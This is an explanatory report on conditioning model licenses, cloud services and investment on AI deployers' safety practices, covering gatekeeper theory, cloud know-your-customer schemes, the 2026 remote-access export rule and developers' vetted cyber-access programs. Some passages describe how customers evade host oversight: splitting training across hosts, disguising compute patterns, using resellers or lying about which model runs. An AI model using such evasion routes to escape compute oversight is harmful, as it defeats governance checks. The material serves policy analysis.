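# Conditioning AI Model Licenses, Cloud Services and Investment on Deployers' Safety Practices

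## Who supplies AI deployers and what leverage suppliers have

Most companies that sell AI products use models trained by others. They license a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download a free one. They rent the computers that run it from a cloud host, and in their early years they rely on investors' money. A company that offers users a product built on someone else's model is a deployer, and the companies that provide it with the model or the computing power are its suppliers. Suppliers and investors can both attach conditions to what they provide. A model developer can forbid certain uses, a cloud host can insist on knowing who its customer is, and an investor can ask for a safety plan before investing.

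A small number of suppliers serve a very large number of deployers, so attaching safety conditions to licenses, cloud services and investment is an attractive way to spread safe practice. This raises the questions of whether suppliers and investors can change how deployers behave, and whether they should be the ones to do it when courts and regulators exist for that purpose.

### One product and the companies behind it

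For example, a start-up might offer a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. When a user types a message, the start-up's software sends it to the model developer's servers, along with hidden instructions about the character's personality, and the model returns a reply. The start-up pays the developer by the amount of text. It rents capacity from a cloud host to run its app and store user accounts and chat histories. Venture funds own part of the company, and a partner at one of them sits on its board.

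*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the path from chip to harm into seven stages: chip makers, cloud hosts, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, enabling platforms such as online marketplaces and social networks, and end users. One company can occupy several stages. Google rents out cloud capacity, develops models and runs its own chatbot, so a deployer's supplier may also be its competitor. The scheme omits investors, as does the supply chain diagram in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which recommends who should do what when a model goes into use. The omission is understandable because investors supply no part of the technology, but they have unusual access to the people who run the companies they fund.

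The model developer sees the most of what the product does because every message and reply passes through its servers, though contracts and privacy law may limit what it keeps and who reads it. It does not see the sign-up page, the advertisements or the complaints inbox. It can cut off access to the model within minutes by disabling the digital key that identifies the start-up's software. The developer loses most of this visibility and leverage if the start-up runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's further involvement, because it then sees no traffic and cannot cut off access. It still has a license, but Partnership on AI notes that open models spread easily beyond the provider's control and that usually only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce the terms.

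The cloud host knows less about content but a lot about how much computing a customer uses. Because it charges by use, it already measures computing operations, hours of chip time and energy, Curl and Rozenshtein observe. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that a host can derive two useful facts from such non-confidential data: the type of job a customer is running (such as training a large model, or inference, which means running a finished one) and the computing power it has consumed. Neither fact would reveal that a chatbot's users are fourteen. The host can, however, cut off access in real time, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. This could well be worse for the start-up than losing its model, because it would lose access to both the app and the user data.

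The investor sees what management reports and whatever else the investment agreement entitles it to, such as accounts, growth figures and perhaps legal complaints. Unlike the model and cloud suppliers, it may hear of plans before they become products. But it is slow to gain leverage from withholding money, because it can't recover what it has already paid and the next funding round may be a year away. In the meantime, its board member can press for changes.

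### Bans and required practices

A supplier's usage policy, which the contract makes binding, can contain both bans ("do not use the model to design weapons") and required practices ("check your users' ages" or "report serious incidents"). Enforcing a ban is very different from enforcing a required practice, even though the two look alike in the policy.

A ban of this kind covers the model's outputs. The developer can enforce it without the start-up's help, by training the model to refuse and scanning traffic for attempts. This works best where the content is harmful whoever asks for it. Curl and Rozenshtein give child sexual abuse material as the clear case and contrast it with misinformation, where the same words may be satire. A ban on weapons design also does not limit a companion chatbot company, since it never wanted to design any. Refusals can weaken, however. *On Regulating Downstream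 AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that companies which fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes, can compromise its safety features and so make rules on the original developer ineffective.

A supplier cannot directly see whether a deployer follows a required practice, because the practice happens inside the deployer's product. Suppose the start-up asks each new user to tick a box confirming that they are eighteen. To decide whether this counts as checking ages, the developer would have to define an adequate check, inspect the sign-up process, and inspect it again after the next redesign. Incident reporting is even harder to verify, because the supplier cannot know that a report is missing unless it already knows about the incident. Curl and Rozenshtein regard defining an "incident" as the core difficulty even for a government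 agency that wanted such reports. They add that it is fairly easy to verify that a company has submitted a model for review and much harder to verify that its internal safety practices match its public commitments. Where outsiders cannot observe compliance, enforcement relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, all of which are expensive for a supplier with thousands of small customers.

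The deployer's own financial interest makes this worse, because effective age checks turn away paying users every month. If rival chatbots have less strict suppliers, only the start-up loses that revenue.

The distinction blurs when a supplier can build a practice into its service. If the developer's own software detects talk of suicide and returns a helpline number, nobody has to verify that the start-up does so. Partnership on AI makes the companies that adapt models and build products on them responsible for application-specific filters, and suggests that model providers give those companies tools such as Llama Guard, a free content-filtering model from Meta. A supplier usually cannot build in age checks or incident reports, because the facts they depend on rarely pass through its servers.

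### Four points at which a condition can act

A supplier or investor can apply conditions when deciding whether to deal with a company. It can also write conditions into the contract, such as an audit right (a right to inspect the customer's records, systems or practices) or a flow-down clause, which requires the customer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers. It can then check compliance during use and impose consequences after a breach.

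| | Model developer | Cloud host | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Asks who the customer is and what it plans to build | Verifies identity, ownership and payment | Examines the company before investing |
| In the contract | Usage policy, audit right, flow-down clause | Usage policy | Promises by the company, rights to information, a board seat |
| During use | Scans prompts and replies | Meters computing, receives complaints of abuse | Reads board reports, questions management |
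| After a breach | Warns, restricts or disables the key | Suspends the account | Refuses further money, votes for new management |

Suppliers have different strengths, and their leverage peaks at different times. An investor probably has the most influence in the weeks before it pays. A model developer's advantage is that it can watch the product run. A cloud host has the fastest and heaviest sanction but the least information on which to use it. Curl and Rozenshtein note from research on crime that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so a host that would almost never learn of a reason to shut down a chatbot should not expect the threat to deter much.

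*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules while models run, and found that the commercial technology behind fifteen of them was already in production. But the technology is ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A deceptive deployer can, for example, lie about which model it is running.

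### Kraakman's tests for a gatekeeper

The standard account of when to enlist one private party against another's misconduct is *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986). It examines the liability that law imposes on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. These gatekeepers are neither the main authors of the wrong nor its main beneficiaries. The usual example is an accountant who will not sign false accounts. Kraakman studied legal compulsion, whereas suppliers set many of their conditions for AI deployers voluntarily, but his theory is still useful because it identifies what a gatekeeper needs to be worth enlisting.

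Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four criteria in the course of applying them to internet companies. Compelled gatekeeping is appropriate where:

1. the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it;
2. private incentives for the gatekeeper to step in are missing or inadequate;
3. the gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could take its business;
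4. legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Ordinary penalties deter some chatbot companies more than others. Courts can reach an established American company. Curl and Rozenshtein recount how a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, alleging that the product's design was defective. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a start-up with only a year's cash in the bank, because it cannot pay much. The argument for stepping in is therefore strongest for a model developer when its customers are small, new or distant, and for a cloud host when no court can identify or reach its customers, which is where Curl and Rozenshtein think control over computing power is most valuable. Company law normally limits investors' losses to what they put in, so a ruinous judgment against a start-up costs them no more than an ordinary business failure, which venture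 funds expect to happen often.

Suppliers' private incentives to enforce safety conditions are largely reputational. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the classical view that a gatekeeper has less to gain from misconduct than its client and more to lose, because its business depends on a reputation built across many clients. Critics answer that reputation fails to restrain gatekeepers when outsiders cannot observe their lapses, when one client's fees grow too important, or when a market is euphoric. All three conditions seem plausible in AI. A model developer earns money on every message, including those children send late at night. It may be named publicly when something goes wrong, which gives it a real incentive to enforce, but the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, states in a model liability bill that leading developers routinely use their contracts to disclaim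 liability and shift it to deployers. A cloud host is less likely to be named. The investor fits the theory worst, because it owns a share of the profits and so benefits when the deployer profits. Whether enforcement pays any of these suppliers depends on the revenue they give up and the liability they avoid.

The demand for reliable prevention is probably the hardest to meet. A start-up that one supplier refuses can go to another and keep offering the harmful product, a problem known as displacement. Moving a chatbot to a different developer's model may take only modest engineering work, and using an open-weight model removes the developer's control altogether. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new providers can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the incumbents may shift activity to less scrupulous providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, which gives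 them considerable power over anyone training a very large model. They have much less power over the operator of a companion chatbot that runs on a small model, who can rent computing power elsewhere. An investor has strong leverage only while the company needs its money and has no other offer.

A developer can detect banned content with little effort because the text is already on its servers, but it needs people to verify a practice. A cloud host would have to look inside its customers' systems, compromising privacy and trade secrets. An investor can easily ask about age checks at a board meeting, but the answer comes from management. Kraakman also counted harm to innocent third parties, as Zittrain notes. Here, cutting off the start-up would also take the service away from its adult users, a few of whom may have come to depend on it.

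In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman's gatekeeper roles, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away parties that look bad on some simple measure, and a chaperone gets to know a client well enough over time to monitor and influence its conduct. A bouncer can enforce many bans, but enforcing required practices takes a chaperone. In the chatbot's supply chain, only the investor with a board seat has that kind of relationship from the start, and that investor also has the most to gain from fast growth.

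### Whether suppliers and investors should do it

A supplier could pass every test and still be the wrong party to enlist. Gatekeeper liability has to work better than simply holding the wrongdoing firm and its staff responsible, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) considers this very difficult to show. Curl and Rozenshtein would hold deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, since deployers control the application and its setting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing power to the records of its conduct, and would hold whoever controls the layer that failed liable. On either view, a missing age check is the start-up's responsibility. The Future of Life Institute considers the leading developers best placed to prevent harm, because only they have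 access to the design choices, training data and test results. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the developer is responsible for fixing a model that encourages self-harm in any product, but not for fixing a deployer's sign-up page.

Placing safety duties on deployers alone could reduce total safety investment. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East modeled safety investment by a model maker and a downstream company. They found that a weak safety rule on the downstream company can lead the model maker to cut its investment by more than the downstream company adds. The rule they modeled was a regulation, but a supplier that passes duties to deployers by contract could also be tempted to invest less in safety.

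Other critics worry about the power that companies gain when they police others. Eugene Volokh, a law professor writing for Reason, argues that companies that must answer for their customers' behavior gain a reason to surveil, investigate and police them, and that the policing may extend to other behavior. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that classical theory treats the people gatekeepers control as sources of misconduct and gives little attention to their rights, while gatekeepers are not held to public service norms. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* is more hopeful about firms that inspect and punish their business partners, since they give regulators with few resources some promising tools, but it warns that poor design would create a large area of unaccountable authority. The companion chatbot illustrates the difficulty, since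 one of the more dependable ways for the model developer to find out whether children are using it is to read its conversations.

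## Customer identity checks by cloud hosts

In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a cloud host verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, much as a bank does when someone opens an account. The host makes these checks before and during service, building on the contracts, payment details and usage records it already holds.

Most proposals and laws on identity checks cover customers that use enormous amounts of computing power, usually to train models, and the companion chatbot start-up would rarely come near their thresholds. The checks still matter for deployers, because a host that suspends a customer for unsafe conduct achieves little if the same people can return under another company name.

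### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed design for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require the checks by law, partly because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them online, and partly to give officials earlier warning of dangerous models.

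A customer's total number of computing operations triggers the identity check. The host can work out this total from the type of chip and the hours on the invoice. Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, worth an estimated $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. They therefore wanted the government to review it regularly.

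An order of this size normally goes through a sales team, which gives the host time to run its checks before signing a contract. If a customer's use grows gradually, the host would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

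The host would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and senior managers. It would also identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company. For owners and key staff, it would record date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. It would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing power is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would then keep comparing use with the stated purpose, and would require an explanation if a company that had promised only to run a finished model appeared to be training one.

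The host would not report every large customer to the government, only those that match a high-risk profile which officials define. A match might rest on:

- an entry on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology;
- owners, directors, internet addresses or heavy data traffic that point to a country of concern;
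- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need.

A report would not by itself end the service. Egan and Heim propose that export law bar hosts from supplying computing power above the threshold to companies on the Entity List without a license, and that the government be able to order a host to pause or stop service to any customer that breaks the scheme's rules. They consider this more precise than controlling chip sales, because a host can switch off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall one that has been exported.

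Only one item on their list of possible requirements concerns safety practice. If the government made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, the host would, before granting access, seek confirmation that a customer had adopted safe development practices, including cybersecurity standards. Access would then depend on the customer's safety practices as well as its identity, though the host would be poorly placed to verify those practices.

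### Inferring the workload from outside

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives hosts a larger part, with four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they record each customer's usage so that investigators can trace an incident. As verifiers, they check what customers have told them or the government. As enforcers, they restrict service. Cutting off an account is the bluntest way to do this, but a host can also stop a single job, reduce a customer's capacity or impose a fine.

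To verify how a customer is using its service, a cloud host must work out what the customer is doing without opening its files. The order itself is a strong clue. In 2024, a customer that asked for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network was probably planning to train a large model. The host can also estimate the computing available to the customer by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental hours and an assumed rate of use. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of any single job. Using this method, *Governing Through the Cloud* calculates that 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed.

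Hosts can get finer signals of what customers are running from data that many already collect for maintenance, such as power draw, traffic between machines and how busy each chip is. A large training run keeps the chips steadily busy, sends data between machines in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. A host could ask customers to declare what they are running, use software to compare the declarations with these signals, and have staff follow up when the result is unclear.

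Researchers trained such software on a public set of more than 3,000 computing jobs, and it identified which of ten model designs a job involved with 95% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that even a 5% error rate may be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job by altering its computing pattern, but this wastes capacity, which may deter customers whose runs cost tens of millions of dollars.

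The method estimates a job's type and size, not the customer's safety practices. Without seeing code or data, a host cannot tell which model is running, what data trained it, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation. Confidential computing, which uses sealed areas inside a chip, might eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work while revealing nothing else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this use in commercial service. Even if it were validated, it would suit facts about computation and not a deployer's age checks.

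### The 2024 proposal and California's SB 1047

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, verify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and report foreign customers who trained very large models. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule had no size threshold for identity checks and excluded American customers. Critics objected that it would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American hosts less competitive.

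The power to refuse service was also limited. The government could have required a host to restrict an account, or a whole jurisdiction, where foreign customers showed a pattern of malicious cyber activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that hosts did not have to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

The proposed rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, Biden's AI order, in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. That revocation did not cover the other order, which Trump signed in 2021 to combat malicious use of cloud services. The Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the rule, so American hosts still seem to have no general duty to identify their customers.

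California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. Its cluster provisions applied to operators of linked machines with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

1. record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment;
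2. assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
3. repeat the assessment each time a returning customer used that much power;
4. keep access records, and retain records of its checks for seven years for the state attorney general;
5. be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous. The state's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, left out the cluster duties.

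Customer checks entered federal practice through conditions on individual chip exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration applied know-your-customer (KYC) requirements case by case, including to exports of certain chips to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorized remote users. It also requires the applicant to list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

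### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

Until late 2026, the law treated renting advanced chips very differently from buying them. Since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever the chips were going. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new remote access rule narrows this exemption considerably but does not abolish it.

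The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain foreign-based companies. It covers customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

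The export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. A company that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies would probably lack the required knowledge, although much would depend on the warning signs it had seen.

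If a data center begins to provide significant computing power to such customers after delivery, its owner or operator must obtain a license, even if it took no part in the original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 SXM lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut, known as sparsity, that skips some of the calculations. The export regulations ignore the shortcut, which halves the speed to about 990:

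990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

So about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the threshold. That is little more than a hundredth of the 60,000 H100s in the earlier calculation, and 760 H100s would need nearly twenty years to perform 10^26 operations. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer models with higher ratings. Egan and Heim count the total computing a customer uses over time, while TPP measures the capacity available at any one moment. The TPP threshold is low enough to cover a company that runs a popular AI product but trains no models, and BIS intends the rule to cover both training and running advanced models.

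Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power used by customers from the listed countries separate, and it regards how capacity is added up as a key issue for public comment.

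Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers before the rule was published have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to get a license. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", so they could lose access to the next generation of chips.

Whether a host needs a license does not depend on its customer's safety practices. Suppose the companion chatbot company grew until it rented 1,000 H100s from a host in Malaysia, and a Beijing group then bought it. Its product and age checks would not have changed, but the host would now need a license. An American competitor with no safeguards at all could rent the same chips without the host needing one. The main exception depends on how the chips are used, and covers commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. According to BIS (2026),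 the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nationality matters there too, as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

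The rule shows that a government can make data center operators investigate who owns their customers. A later law could add a question about customers' safety practices to the same procedure, though someone would still have to check the answers.

### The banking precedent

Banks have the longest experience with this kind of duty. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more "structuring", in which customers split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. These early years suggest that such a duty has little effect without penalties. The duty need not come from law, since card networks require banks by contract to police merchants.

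The best-known test of identity checks is *Global Shell Games* (2014), a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. Posing as consultants seeking to set up companies, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify the people who own or control each company. The researchers varied the emails at random. Some presented a low-risk customer, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the identification rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

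Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A hint of terrorism made firms more cautious, but a risk of corruption or a reminder of the rules made little difference. Firms demanded identification less often when they were offered extra money.

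The experiment tested firms that form companies, not banks, and measured only their answers to emails. Its results still raise a problem for cloud hosts, because the checks that Egan and Heim propose rely partly on company records. A company's papers may look in order to the host even if the formation firm never asked who owned it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US duty on companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The finding about extra money is also a concern, because any host would badly want to keep a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips.

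Estimates of how much crime the anti-money laundering system stops are very low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) estimated that authorities seize or freeze probably about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

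These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they compare money recovered with a rough guess at total criminal proceeds. They also leave out convictions that relied on bank records and crimes that people abandoned because hiding the money had become too difficult. Joras Ferwerda (2009) found less crime in countries that cooperate more closely against money laundering, but it is hard to tell from a comparison between countries which caused which. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) found that official evaluations of national systems made little use of data that could show whether the systems work. After several decades of these checks, nobody can say with much confidence how much crime they prevent.

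Hosts have some advantages over banks. A bank must find a few suspicious payments among millions. Few customers can afford to train a leading model, so a host could investigate each one in depth. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that banks far outnumber the hosts that can handle such training. These advantages shrink as the threshold falls. At 760 chips there are more customers to investigate and more hosts to supervise, and checking ordinary deployers would be much like checking retail bank customers.

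### Splitting, reselling and owning

A developer could evade the checks by dividing a large training job among several hosts so that none of them sees enough of it to act, much as people split bank deposits to stay below reporting thresholds (known as structuring). *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this would be hard if the threshold were set slightly above the computing power used to train the largest existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much, so the developer would have to find more than ten capable hosts, spread the training over them and avoid notice at every one.

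That answer is good for training at the frontier but poor for a threshold of 760 chips. Someone who wanted 7,000 chips could rent 700 from each of ten operators, and Morrison Foerster's account of the rule suggests that capacity in unconnected data centers is not added together. Running a finished model is also much easier to divide than training one, because separate copies can answer different users without exchanging data.

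Hosts could detect more splitting by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict this between competitors, but they are encouraged by official US statements that sharing information about cybersecurity threats need not cause antitrust problems. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

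If a customer is a reseller, a host can identify it correctly and still not know who is using the chips. The 2024 proposal would have bound foreign resellers directly, and the 2026 rule covers indirect as well as direct access. In practice, each company in the chain depends on the honesty of the next. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

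Companies that own their hardware, including some of the largest developers, have no host to check them. Other large developers have close financial ties to their hosts, as OpenAI has to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon. *Governing Through the Cloud* would extend the duties to in-house computing. It acknowledges that developer and host would then share an interest in false reports, and suggests direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A company with a small open-weight model can run it on a few servers of its own, where no cloud host would check its identity. The 2026 rule would not cover that company either, because its chips would fall far below the threshold.

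### Privacy

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality as well as computing power, and many would object to a host that studied their work and passed reports to a government. They have some reason to worry, since in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might well move to hosts outside the United States, which would harm American companies and leave the government knowing less than before.

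Defenders reply that the schemes need only business information and technical measurements, most of which hosts already have, and that the schemes affect only a few large companies. European data protection law places fewer limits on data about companies than on personal data. Hosts can sometimes act on such records alone. In 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after a review that relied on Microsoft's own business records, not on the content the unit had stored in its Azure cloud.

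This reply is fair for a scheme with a high threshold, but it does not cover everything hosts would collect. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and dates of birth of directors and owners, who are private individuals even if their company is large. *Governing Through the Cloud* concedes that some technical measurements could reveal details of a customer's data. The reply also applies poorly to the 2024 proposal, which would have required hosts to verify every foreign customer, even a student renting one machine for an afternoon.

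## How model developers vet customers before granting access

Model developers ask most customers for far less information than cloud hosts would have to collect under the proposed identity checks. A company in a supported country can open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, enter its payment details, accept the usage policy and start sending requests. The developers check customers more closely before granting access to certain models and features, and most closely for models capable enough at hacking or biology to help an attacker.

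### Levels of access

In April 2025, OpenAI added an access level above open sign-up. Organizations could unlock advanced models by having someone present a valid government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current procedure, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, includes a business check and an identity check, and a customer may need one or both depending on the product. In the business check, the customer supplies its legal name, address, official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the company for compliance and other risks. In the identity check, an individual photographs a physical ID and sometimes takes a selfie.

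The companion chatbot start-up could probably pass both checks without any safeguards for children. It would have to describe its business accurately, but OpenAI's list of requirements does not cover how a customer's product treats its users.

Trusted-access programs are stricter. OpenAI launched one for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and Anthropic followed in April. Vetted customers often get the same model as everyone else, with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is for vetted customers and has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. OpenAI similarly offers "reduced refusals" on some general models and reserves its specialized cyber models for approved organizations.

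| Level | Open to | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Customers in supported countries | General models with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI organization verification | Customers who pass the checks | Certain further models, products and features |
| Anthropic Defense Access; OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals in defensive work, such as analyzing malware |
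| Anthropic Red Team Access; OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attacks on computer systems to find their weaknesses |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | Authorized attacks on, for example, power grids |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations with a further approval | A specialized cybersecurity model |

Both developers also run programs for biologists. OpenAI has one for its general models and separate arrangements for GPT-Rosalind, its model for advanced life sciences research.

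### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

A firm that breaks into its clients' systems with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, would apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an administrator to submit one application for the whole organization.

The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm must also prove that it does this kind of work. One credential in its own name is enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually does not accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

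The firm then describes its work and how it will use Claude. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

For security, the applicant attests to six controls:

- logins that resist phishing;
- access keys replaced at least every seven days;
- accounts on the company's own domain;
- devices that the company controls;
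- limits on outgoing network traffic;
- background checks on staff.

Anthropic's list of documents to prepare does not include proof of these controls, but its software enforces some of the program's rules. In the developer console, Red Team Access works only with access keys turned off. If more than 75 people have access, everyone loses it until the number falls to 75 or fewer.

Anthropic keeps data on how participants use the models so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

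Admission covers only independent research, such as bug hunting, and work on the applicant's own systems. A testing firm therefore needs a second approval to use the program for clients. Its staff must operate Claude themselves and review the results, and the client may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products, but so far only those whose users cannot direct the model. Access for these applicants depends partly on how they design their product, which is closer to a safety condition on a deployer than anything in the ordinary checks.

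Anthropic does not publish a renewal date. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a firm that serves customers without approval risks removal.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

An organization applies to Daybreak by filling in a form about itself and its intended use. Under OpenAI's program terms, it warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-verification company Persona emails the applicant's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI then conducts its own checks of eligibility and suitability. In these checks, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. If OpenAI approves, the customer's administrator must turn on access for particular users or projects.

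Daybreak Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through one company-controlled system. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must normally come from internet addresses the customer has registered in advance. OpenAI verifies the required security setup before giving an approved organization access to GPT-6 Cyber.

Approval does not exempt a customer from data retention, and the customer must request that exemption separately. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or use it for traffic from their own customers, and directs companies with such plans to a partner program. A participant must immediately report any suspected misuse of its credentials and is responsible for everything done with them. If its use breaks the terms and leads to third-party claims, it must compensate OpenAI, and the usual cap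 on liability does not apply. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It can also demand more documents at any time, though its terms set no date for renewal.

### Checks and promises

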